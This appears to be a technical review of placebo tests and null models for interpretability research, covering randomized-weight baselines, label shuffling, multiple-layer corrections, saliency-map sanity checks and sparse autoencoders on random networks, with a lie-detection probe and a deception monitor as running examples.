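| The activations contain the information | The same activations with shuffled labels | Shuffled labels give equally good scores | Randomization inference |
| Training put the information there | The same architecture with random weights | Untrained copies score as well | Placebo population |
| The model uses the information | Random directions of the same size at the same layer | Changing them alters the behavior as much | Placebo treatment |
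| The effect is specific to the concept | Fake concepts, and behaviors the concept should not affect | Fake concepts work as well, or unrelated behaviors change as much | Placebo treatment and placebo outcome |
| A circuit carries out the task | Random circuits of the same size | Random circuits reproduce the behavior as well | Placebo treatment |
| A monitor will work in deployment | Honest conversations that resemble lies in topic and wording | The monitor flags them about as often as lies | Placebo population |

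A finding can pass one comparison and fail another. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, used a separate control for each rival explanation of why models pretrained on brain recordings seem to diagnose disease. On a Korean dementia dataset, one pretrained model had an AUROC of 0.570, while a copy with random weights reached 0.667. On seizure detection, the same model outperformed its random copy, 0.793 to 0.691. But a conventional classifier with hand-built features reached 0.739, and the confidence interval for the model's lead over that classifier included zero. None of the tasks met all four of Zare's conditions for attributing performance to pretraining.

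The null model must also match the real case on everything that affects the statistic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery on one small model under thousands of defensible settings and measured how often two settings led to different statements about how the model works. Real circuits gave conflicting statements for 73% of pairs and random circuits for 68%, so the real ones looked less stable than chance. But very large random circuits touch every component of the model, so they always produce the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the conflict rates were 27% for real circuits and 42% for random ones.

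Two reasonable null models can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests whether several interpretability metrics track how well 21 language models transfer skills between languages. For one metric, shuffling the transfer scores among all the models gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling them only among models of the same family gave p = 0.405. The metric distinguished families, but there was no good evidence that it distinguished models within a family. Another metric passed both tests.

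Network scientists have run into the same problem with social and biological networks. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) applies several null models to 55 real networks and finds that rejection under one did not imply rejection under another. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) concludes that null models differ in their statistical assumptions as well as in how they shuffle. A p-value is therefore hard to interpret without a description of its null model.

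### Nobody drew the trained network at random

The labels are exchangeable by design if the team flipped a coin to decide which conversations got the instruction to deceive, but the team has to assume exchangeability if it collected statements that were already true or false. In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) call a test that relies on this assumption a "quasi-randomization test", because the computation is the same as in a randomization test but the justification is different.

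They show how much the choice of what to shuffle can matter with an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend services one at a time, in random order. Using the simplest test statistic, they tested whether patients stayed longer afterward. Shuffling the order of the wards, which the researchers had randomized, gave p = 0.083. Shuffling which ward each patient had visited gave a p-value that rounded to zero, but nobody had assigned patients to wards at random, and the wards had different specialties.

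Comparing the trained model with random networks also tests a null hypothesis that is already known to be false. Suppose the lie probe scores higher on the trained model than on any of 99 untrained copies, so that p = 0.01. This p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that the model's weights are one more draw from the random initialization. But the developer trained the model, so rejecting that hypothesis shows little about lying.

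Training changes many things at once, and any of them could raise the test statistic. For example, a trained model has learned that "deceive", "mislead" and "trick" are related, so its activations for these words are similar. A probe trained on some wordings of the instruction would then also work on others, so it could do better on the trained model than on the untrained copies even if the trained model had no internal signal for lying as such.

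When the null model has fully random weights, findings that random networks produce just as readily will usually fail the test, though about 5% of them will pass by luck. A finding that comes from some other product of training can pass easily. Méloux and colleagues' claim that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain after this test is therefore too strong. Economists face a similar restriction when they choose which regions to treat. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) advises against judging such experiments by reassigning the treatment among regions, because the choice was deliberate.

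The team can better judge whether a probe's result is specific to the named concept by checking how much training the model helps probes for other concepts. Say the lie probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on the trained model and 0.90 on untrained copies. The team could train another probe to separate conversations with an instruction to be cheerful from those with an instruction to be formal. If that probe's AUROC is also 0.08 higher on the trained model, the gain on lying is probably part of a general improvement in representing instructions. If it is only 0.01 higher, and the second probe had as much room to improve, the gain on lying has more to do with lying or something closely tied to it.

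Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If untrained copies do about as well as the trained model, the probe's accuracy is no longer evidence that training put the information there. This conclusion doesn't require assuming that the model was drawn at random.

### Four null models for a network

Méloux and colleagues list several ways to build a null model from a network, and each is suited to a different question.

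Full reinitialization replaces every weight with a fresh random value. Researchers use it to ask whether a finding depends on training at all.

Block-level reinitialization randomizes only some of the layers. If researchers keep the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model has learned for each token, they can test whether the layers add any information beyond the embeddings. Méloux and colleagues did this with Pythia-160m, a small language model, by training probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, compared with about 38% after a pass through randomized layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomized ones. If the researchers had compared the trained model only with random guessing, they would have credited its layers with geographic information that was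 already in the embeddings.

Rotation multiplies the activations by a random orthogonal matrix, which changes the individual numbers but preserves all distances and angles. It suits claims about particular neurons. If one neuron stands out as a signal of deception, the best single coordinate after a random rotation should usually predict deception less well. Rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because training finds rotated coefficients that give the same predictions. With a standard ridge penalty, which treats all directions alike, the real result ties with the result from every random rotation, so the p-value is 1.

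Partly trained checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help researchers find out when a structure appeared. If a team claims that safety training created a deception feature, it should compare the final model with the checkpoint from just before safety training. An untrained network would be a poor comparison, because it also lacks everything the model learned from ordinary text. But a few checkpoints from one training run are not random draws, so ranking the final model among them doesn't give a valid p-value. Researchers can only report the size of the difference and how much it varies, ideally over several training runs.

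### Thirty-two layers and one maximum

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer to test. In a model with 32 layers, they might test each one at the 5% level. If the layers were independent and contained nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

Layers are not independent, because each builds on the one before, so the real figure is usually lower. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence, but it requires p ≤ 0.05/32, or 1/640, at each layer, so the team would need at least 639 draws. That may take a lot of compute if each draw is an untrained network that needs its own activations and probes.

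Taking the maximum within each draw avoids this. The team runs the analysis on all 32 layers of the real model and keeps only the highest score. It does the same for each untrained copy, then ranks the real maximum among the random maxima. This is a single test, so 19 draws are enough to reach p = 0.05. The correlation between layers needs no separate adjustment because layers build on one another in the untrained copies too. The method has a long history in brain imaging, where *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) traces the permutation approach to a 1996 paper.

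In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether demographic groups with similar survey answers also have similar activations in Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Robbani shuffled the groups repeatedly and recorded the highest correlation among all the heads each time. The threshold that only 5% of shuffles exceeded ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. A head with a correlation of 0.40 could therefore be just the highest of 1,024 chance correlations.

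The maximum test corrects the p-value but not the estimated effect size. For groups defined by race and religion, Robbani's best head had a correlation of 0.45 and a corrected p-value of 0.0155. When Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.32. The best result in a large search is usually partly due to luck, so researchers should report the estimate from data that weren't used to choose the head.

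The scores also have to be comparable across layers. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain this for locations in the brain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. Suppose untrained copies have an average AUROC of 0.90 at layer 1 and 0.70 at layer 20, with a standard deviation of 0.02 at both. A trained model that scores 0.85 at layer 20 is far above the untrained copies at that layer, but still below a typical untrained copy's score at layer 1. The team can fix this by converting each score to the number of standard deviations from its layer's average. It should compute the averages and standard deviations from the trained model and the copies together, so that it treats them all alike.

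A significant maximum is evidence that at least one layer has an effect. Researchers can compare the other layers with the same random maxima to see which also pass. But *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) cautions that the basic guarantee covers only the case where no location has an effect. Limiting false alarms at some locations while others have real effects takes further assumptions. A team that can name one layer in advance avoids this problem.

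The number of draws also depends on how many claims the team will test. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), each main test compares removing one direction or subspace with removing 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501. Multiplying by eight to correct for the eight main tests raises it to only about 0.016. With 100 draws, even a result that beat all of them would have had a corrected p-value of about 0.08.

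### The positive control and the rule for passing

A pipeline that never finds anything also passes every placebo test, so the team needs a positive control. The team could add a signal of known strength to the activations of an untrained copy of the model and count how often the test detects it. Repeating this with weaker signals measures the test's power and shows how large an effect it could miss.

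Braun's results show why the positive control should resemble the real case. In simulations, the final version of the protocol had 80% power to detect a separation of one to two percentage points of accuracy. But when Braun applied it to real models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, it detected no contamination. It also detected none in four comparisons on ordinary models. Because the protocol missed known contamination, those four results are little evidence either way, though without the test on contaminated models they might have looked like evidence that the ordinary models were clean.

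The team then writes down what will count as a pass. For the lie probe, the rule might require p ≤ 0.05 for the maximum over layers against 199 untrained copies, an AUROC at least 0.05 above the average for those copies, and detection of the planted signal in at least 80% of trials. The AUROC margin matters because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a precise experiment. The rule should also name the null models, because trying five and reporting only the easiest to beat is a very weak test.

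Before the main run, Mahale fixed the thresholds and the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. A dated log recorded later changes and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. One of the planned discovery methods did not run, and Mahale reported this instead of quietly replacing the method.

### Running the test and reporting it

Every random draw has to go through the whole analysis, including any choices the researchers based on the data. One test in *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) rechooses the probe's regularization, a setting that limits overfitting, after every shuffle of the labels. If the real probe gets the best of ten settings and the shuffled probes get only one, the comparison favors the real probe.

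Treating an estimate as a fixed number causes a similar error. Braun's statistic subtracts a placebo baseline estimated from a random split of the data. The first calculation used the same baseline in every shuffle and gave p = 0.0075. But the baseline varied more between splits than the results varied between shuffles. When Braun included that variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

Random comparisons cover only part of what can go wrong. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

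- **Estimation error.** The data are finite, so the result may owe something to luck or change with a new sample.
- **Misspecification.** No explanation of the chosen kind fits well. A linear probe, for example, may be unable to express how the model represents lying.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- **A mismatch between estimate and claim.** The experiment measures one thing and the paper claims another, as when a probe's accuracy becomes "the model uses this feature".

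Randomization inference deals mainly with estimation error. A well-chosen null model also guards against some mismatches, because the team has to state what the result would look like if the claim were false. The other two failures can go undetected however many random draws the team makes. For example, a circuit may outperform every random circuit of its size even though a different circuit does too.

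Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a reporting workflow that requires more than a p-value. Researchers first state which behavior and inputs they want to explain, what questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They then report how much error remains even for the best explanation, to check for misspecification. If several explanations fit equally well, they report all of them. They show how the result varies with random seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and test it against explicit null models. Finally, they say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives they have not ruled out. Méloux and colleagues want every paper to state its null models, uncertainty and scope, even if it doesn't use their formal notation.

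### Objections to making such tests standard

The most practical objection is that these tests take too much compute. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of them don't require retraining the model, that several null models take one forward pass or less, and that 20 draws are enough. Shuffling labels can take even less compute. Braun uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each new shuffle takes one multiplication per layer. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for a 24-layer model with 1,000 questions per set would take seconds on a laptop. The reply is weaker for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE, and for a large model 19 extra training runs could take more compute than the original study. A team in that position can use fewer draws and report the comparison without a p-value, which is still much better than no comparison.

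Researchers doing exploratory work have good reason to leave out the tests, because they need to follow up weak leads. Méloux and colleagues exclude such work from their framework because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. But once someone relies on a finding to argue that a model is safe, the exemption should end. The team should then state the claim and test it on new data, since the data that suggested an idea will nearly always appear to support it.

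Some researchers argue that if saliency maps or probes give spurious results, the field should replace them with better methods rather than add more statistics. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies introduced one method at a time. Researchers also have to show that a new method is better, because one that finds as much in a random network as in a trained one has the same problem as the method it replaced.

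Researchers who judge a tool only by whether it is useful also need a comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.69 on a probing task and 0.73 on an editing task, while the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. Someone who looked only at the trained SAEs' scores would have credited the learned features with results that mostly did not depend on them.

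The objection is partly right about monitors, because a company that wants to catch lies has no reason to care whether an untrained network could have produced the same alarm. The right comparison is a simpler detector, such as a classifier that reads only the conversation. If both catch 60% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor works, but reading the model's activations hasn't improved detection.

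## Randomizing the network's weights

The best-known placebo test in interpretability replaces a network's weights with random ones and checks whether the method still gives the same explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for image classifiers. At the time, researchers often judged saliency maps by eye, which is unreliable. A map that highlights the bird when the network answers "bird" looks like a good explanation, but an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network, highlights the bird too. Some popular saliency methods produced maps that looked strikingly like an edge detector's.

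### How the test works

The researcher makes a saliency map of an image with the trained network, then replaces the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, maps the same image again, and measures how similar the two maps are. They randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no trained weights are left. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. Their main example was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomized it in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

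In independent randomization, the researcher randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. This helps show which layers a map depends on.

A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot when random weights replace the learned ones. If it hardly changes, it can't help debug the network, because a broken network would give nearly the same map. The test evaluates a method rather than a single finding, and it produces a similarity score instead of a p-value.

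Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. Two used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it once with the signs of the pixel values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and once with absolute values, which keep only the strength of the evidence. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages and variation of small patches, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

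In a companion test, the researcher randomizes the data by shuffling the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and then trains a new copy of the network. Adebayo and colleagues trained each copy until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They compared each copy's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same can't be explaining how images relate to labels or, in their example, how CT scans relate to diagnoses.

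### Which methods passed in 2018

Most of the methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly.

| Method | How it makes a map | What happened when the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient as it is | The map changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | Weights the patterns in the last convolutional layer by their gradients, giving a coarse map | The map changed (pass) |
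| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative values to zero while working back through the network | The map hardly changed (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map | The map hardly changed (fail) |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | The outline remained, but the signs changed (mixed) |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | The outline remained, but the signs changed (mixed) |

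In the mixed cases, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone looking only at the map would have missed.

The failures could matter in medicine. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, then used guided backpropagation to map one X-ray. The map looked nearly identical when they randomized all the network's weights. A radiologist who used the trained network's map to check that it relied on the right bones would have been just as reassured by the map from the randomized network.

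The results for shuffled labels were similar. Gradient maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, many values changed sign but the digit's shape remained, so an analyst could have mistaken the maps for legitimate ones.

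One of two reasons a random network can give a sensible-looking map is that some methods multiply the gradient by the input. Where an MNIST image is black, its pixel values are zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the two products still resembled each other because the photograph dominated both.

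The other reason is the network's architecture. A simple example is a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies one 3 × 3 filter at every position in the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby positions gave a positive result. In a patch of plain sky, this pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore produces a map with visible edges.

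### Signs, zeros and the choice of task

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop integrated gradients, replied to an early version of the study in *A Note about*. They argued that the method's apparent failure came from how the study measured similarity. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black image as the starting point, integrated gradients gives all of them a value of exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 after the same half of the entries in each is set to zero.

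When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute values fell sharply once the output layer was random, then leveled off at about 0.4. The maps were then about as similar as two unrelated maps of the same image would be, since multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers gave results with an average correlation of 0.424. With the signs included, the correlation between the maps fell to zero.

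Sundararajan and Taly's result shows that pure noise is a poor baseline for comparing maps from a method that multiplies by the input. Both maps are multiplied by the same image, so their expected similarity under the null hypothesis is well above zero. Sundararajan and Taly examined only one method on one dataset, MNIST, and they agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. The full version of the original study, published four months later, reports correlations both with and without the signs of the maps' values.

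A method can also fail the test because of the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for an untrained network might highlight the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) describe this as confounding in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps. If the images contain only one object, the two maps can agree even though the method is sensitive to the weights.

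They therefore designed tasks where the correct map for a trained network should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, each image was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation maps from a network trained to about 77% accuracy highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both. Plain gradients gave the same result. On MNIST digits with an added shape, the maps highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to identify.

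These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both methods pass it on a suitable task. But if trained and random networks give the same map of an X-ray, that map is still no evidence of what training achieved on that task, even if the method works on pairs of photographs.

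### Why a better score can mean a worse map

Using the similarity score to rank methods creates another problem, because the ranking can conflict with the results of other tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) compared it with the ranking from an occlusion test, which blurs the parts of the image that the map marks as most important and measures how quickly the network's confidence in its answer falls. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the occlusion test, but worse than all three on the randomization test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each connection's contribution, showed the same reversal.

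Part of the explanation is that noise scores well. SSIM multiplies several terms, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the term is close to zero. A "saliency method" that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so they get some of their good scores for the same reason.

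Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network's behavior in place, because the lower layers keep their trained weights until the last steps. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can, whatever its weights, so a correct map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, an older image classifier, features such as the surface of a lake remained irrelevant.

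Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and the stronger group's contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. The parts of the image that caused the large activations will therefore usually still dominate the new map.

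Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer and add them to its result. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, another image classifier, and found that its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. A correct map should therefore stay partly the same. Researchers who tune a method to make its maps change as much as possible may end up with one that adds noise.

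These objections apply mainly to partly randomized networks and to SSIM. They are weaker for the X-ray example, where every weight was random. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, since blurred patches create images unlike those the network saw in training. Binder and colleagues accept the original idea that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it does, not to rank methods by how much the map changes.

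### The revised tests and their use today

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, the smooth version, adds random noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 maps before comparing networks. Averaging removes much of the noise in the maps, so noisy methods get less undeserved credit. Gradient-based methods did worse on this version, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the original differences.

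Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights.

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is low when most pixels have nearly the same value and high when the values spread evenly over many bins. If complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The score requires only two maps per image and avoids the problem of the half-randomized network.

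The efficient version changed the rankings considerably and put guided backpropagation above the gradient methods. No method was best on every task. Every method showed some change, so all passed when the test was scored yes or no, but Hedström and colleagues judged them all poor in absolute terms. In some settings, GradCAM and two other methods ranked slightly below random maps.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they withstood small disturbances and reacted to large ones. Across 16 combinations of networks, datasets and saliency methods, the original test never scored highest. But all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and many differences were smaller than their margins of error. The efficient version is also weak because its histogram ignores where the values are. If randomizing the weights moved the highlighted area from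 the dog to the sofa without changing its values, the score would be zero, as if the map had not changed.

Researchers still use the test, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for methods that assign importance to inputs, calls the weight and label randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless in practice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading test on 565 photographs but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. In remote sensing, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the efficient version and considers randomization measures robust for scene classification.

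The test's result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports several measures for the same maps before and after full randomization. The cosine similarity for its own method was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of the pixels overlapped by 10.9%, close to the roughly 10% expected for unrelated rankings. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps. If every value in two maps lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, whatever their patterns. Researchers therefore need to know what score unrelated maps of the same kind would get, which Sundararajan and Taly worked out for integrated gradients.

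### Probes on a hundred untrained networks

Comparison with random networks is simpler for probes, because a probe's accuracy is already a single number. Random networks have also yielded plausible sparse autoencoder features and causal alignments with algorithms, but the source of the result is easier to see with probes. Méloux and colleagues ran three probing experiments, each with 100 random reinitializations as the null model.

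Linear probes for sentiment, trained on 1,000 film-review sentences and scored by ten-fold cross-validation, did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained BERT's advantage over them grew in the later layers but remained statistically insignificant.

For parts of speech, they trained one probe per layer to label each word in 500 sentences as a noun, a verb and so on. The trained network did well at every layer compared with always choosing the most common label, but only its middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and by a much smaller margin. The comparison with random networks therefore removed most of the apparent effect, but the remaining pattern matched earlier research, which had also found these probes to be most accurate in BERT's middle layers.

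In the experiment on place names in Pythia-160m, the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings. The embeddings alone had an R² (the share of the variation explained) of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Adding random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the trained layers passed the randomization test.

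A difference of 25 standard deviations is very unlikely to be luck, but it isn't necessarily large. If the random copies differ little from one another, even a small gain in R² is many standard deviations. Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. Trained layers can also beat random ones by preserving more of the information in the embeddings, without adding any. For example, a trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random layers at 0.38 while making location harder to read than it was in the embeddings. To claim that the trained layers add geographic information, researchers have to show that those layers beat both the random layers and the embeddings.

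With 100 random networks, none of BERT's twelve layers could reach the p ≤ 0.0042 that a Bonferroni correction requires, however well the layer scored. Taking the maximum score over layers in each network would solve this without more random networks.

### What a failure means

In the BERT experiment, the probe beat guessing at every layer, so the layers do contain information about sentiment. Accuracy above guessing combines what the input supplies with what the trained layers add. Probing the random networks gives an estimate of the input's contribution, and failing the test means that the researchers could not detect any further contribution from the trained layers.

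Failing to detect an improvement does not show that there is none. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could miss a small improvement. The largest possible improvement may also be small. If the words alone allow 80% accuracy and no linear probe could exceed 83%, even an excellent network can add only three points. A positive control with a planted signal would show how large an improvement must be for the test to detect it.

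A network can also learn a great deal that the probe doesn't measure. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) gives an example from a GFlowNet, a model trained to generate varied objects that score well on some goal, here molecules that might be useful as drugs. Probes could read chemical properties from the trained network's activations, but they did almost as well on an untrained network. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and for molecular size and weight the untrained network was slightly better. Training raised the score by at most 0.036 on any property.

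Training had changed the network, since only the trained one could generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that these probes are insensitive to what training accomplished and that nobody should use them as evidence of learned chemistry. The untrained control was also easy to run because it needed only the network's architecture, even though the trained weights no longer existed.

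The gap between trained and random networks can be much wider in language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features directly in the activations of three models and repeated the search on random copies. The trained models had average scores of 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing, and the random copies had 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random copies' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. With a threshold of 0.75, the search found no features in two of the random copies but still found 11 of 175 in the random copy of Mistral 7B. Each model had only one random copy, so the smallest possible p-value for any of them is 1/2, and the gap is convincing only because it is so large.

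Researchers can make the comparison more informative by choosing a task that can't be solved from the words alone, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. To test whether a model represents the truth of statements about cities, a team could use two true statements, "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", and two false ones, "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". Every word appears equally often in true and false statements. A linear probe that sees only the average of the word embeddings gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so no choice of coefficients can put both true statements above both false ones.

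Random layers mix words together, so a probe on a random network might still learn to separate these four sentences. It should fail on cities that were not in the probe's training data, because a random network contains no information about where they are. If a probe on the trained model succeeds on those cities, the words alone are no longer a plausible explanation, and the result is much better evidence that training gave the model a representation of truth, or of something closely related, such as how often two names appear together.

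## Testing sparse autoencoders against random networks and random features

Researchers choose a probe's concept before training it, so they can pick one that nobody could identify from the words alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns tens of thousands of features that researchers didn't choose in advance. They therefore judge SAEs largely by average scores, such as how accurately the features reconstruct the activations and how well a language model can describe what each feature responds to.

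Researchers use two placebo tests to check whether these scores measure what they are assumed to measure. In the first, they train an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights. If the scores stay high, they are not evidence that the network learned anything. In the second, they keep the trained network but freeze part of the SAE at random values, which shows whether a high score is evidence that the SAE learned to find the network's features. A score can fail one test and pass the other. Reconstruction accuracy fails the first because it is similar for trained and random networks, but passes the second because it drops when part of the SAE is frozen.

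### Ordinary autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- **Step 0.** The model's own weights from before any training.
- **Fully re-randomized.** Random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
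- **Re-randomized except for the embeddings.** The same, but the model keeps its trained token embeddings.
- **Control.** The weights are the trained ones, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

For each of 100 features per SAE, a large language model wrote a description based on the passages where the feature was most active. The model was then given the description and passages with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The interpretability score is the AUROC of these judgments.

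In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar between the trained and random versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change these findings.

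The interpretability score was insensitive to the SAE as well as to the network. In one check, Heap and colleagues shrank the dictionary from 64 times the number of activations to twice that number, and cut the active features allowed per token from 32 to four. Reconstruction became clearly worse, but the interpretability scores stayed about the same.

### Why a random network has readable features

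A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for a token are x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is a list of mostly zeros that records which features are present. A random weight matrix W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z.

Although the directions have changed, z is still the same, so if one entry of z was nonzero only for the word "papers", an SAE can still find a feature that is active only on "papers". Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of these effects matters more in language models.

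The examples fit this explanation. One feature from an untrained model was active on "papers", and one from a re-randomized model was active on "small". A feature from the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Some descriptions were poor. For example, a feature from a random network that was active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark, was described as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

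Researchers at Anthropic had seen similar features in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a small one-layer language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary pieces of computer code or mathematical typesetting. The researchers concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Automatic scores also differed between the trained and randomized models, which Heap and colleagues consider consistent with their own results for small models.

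In an online reply to the Pythia study, one researcher argued that the scores are similar because of single-token features, which are the easiest to describe because "active on this token" predicts them almost perfectly. The Pythia data support this argument. In the random networks, features that were active on a wider variety of tokens tended to score worse. But the argument also supports the study's main point, because it implies that a dictionary of word detectors can get a high average score.

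The same researcher argued that trained networks have features that random ones lack, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text. That example would need its own test, because an SAE could find position features even in an untrained network. GPT-2, for instance, adds a different vector at each position, even before training.

### Measures that separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that showed a difference. For each feature, they calculated the share p(v) of its total activation that fell on each token v in its top examples, and then the entropy

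H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

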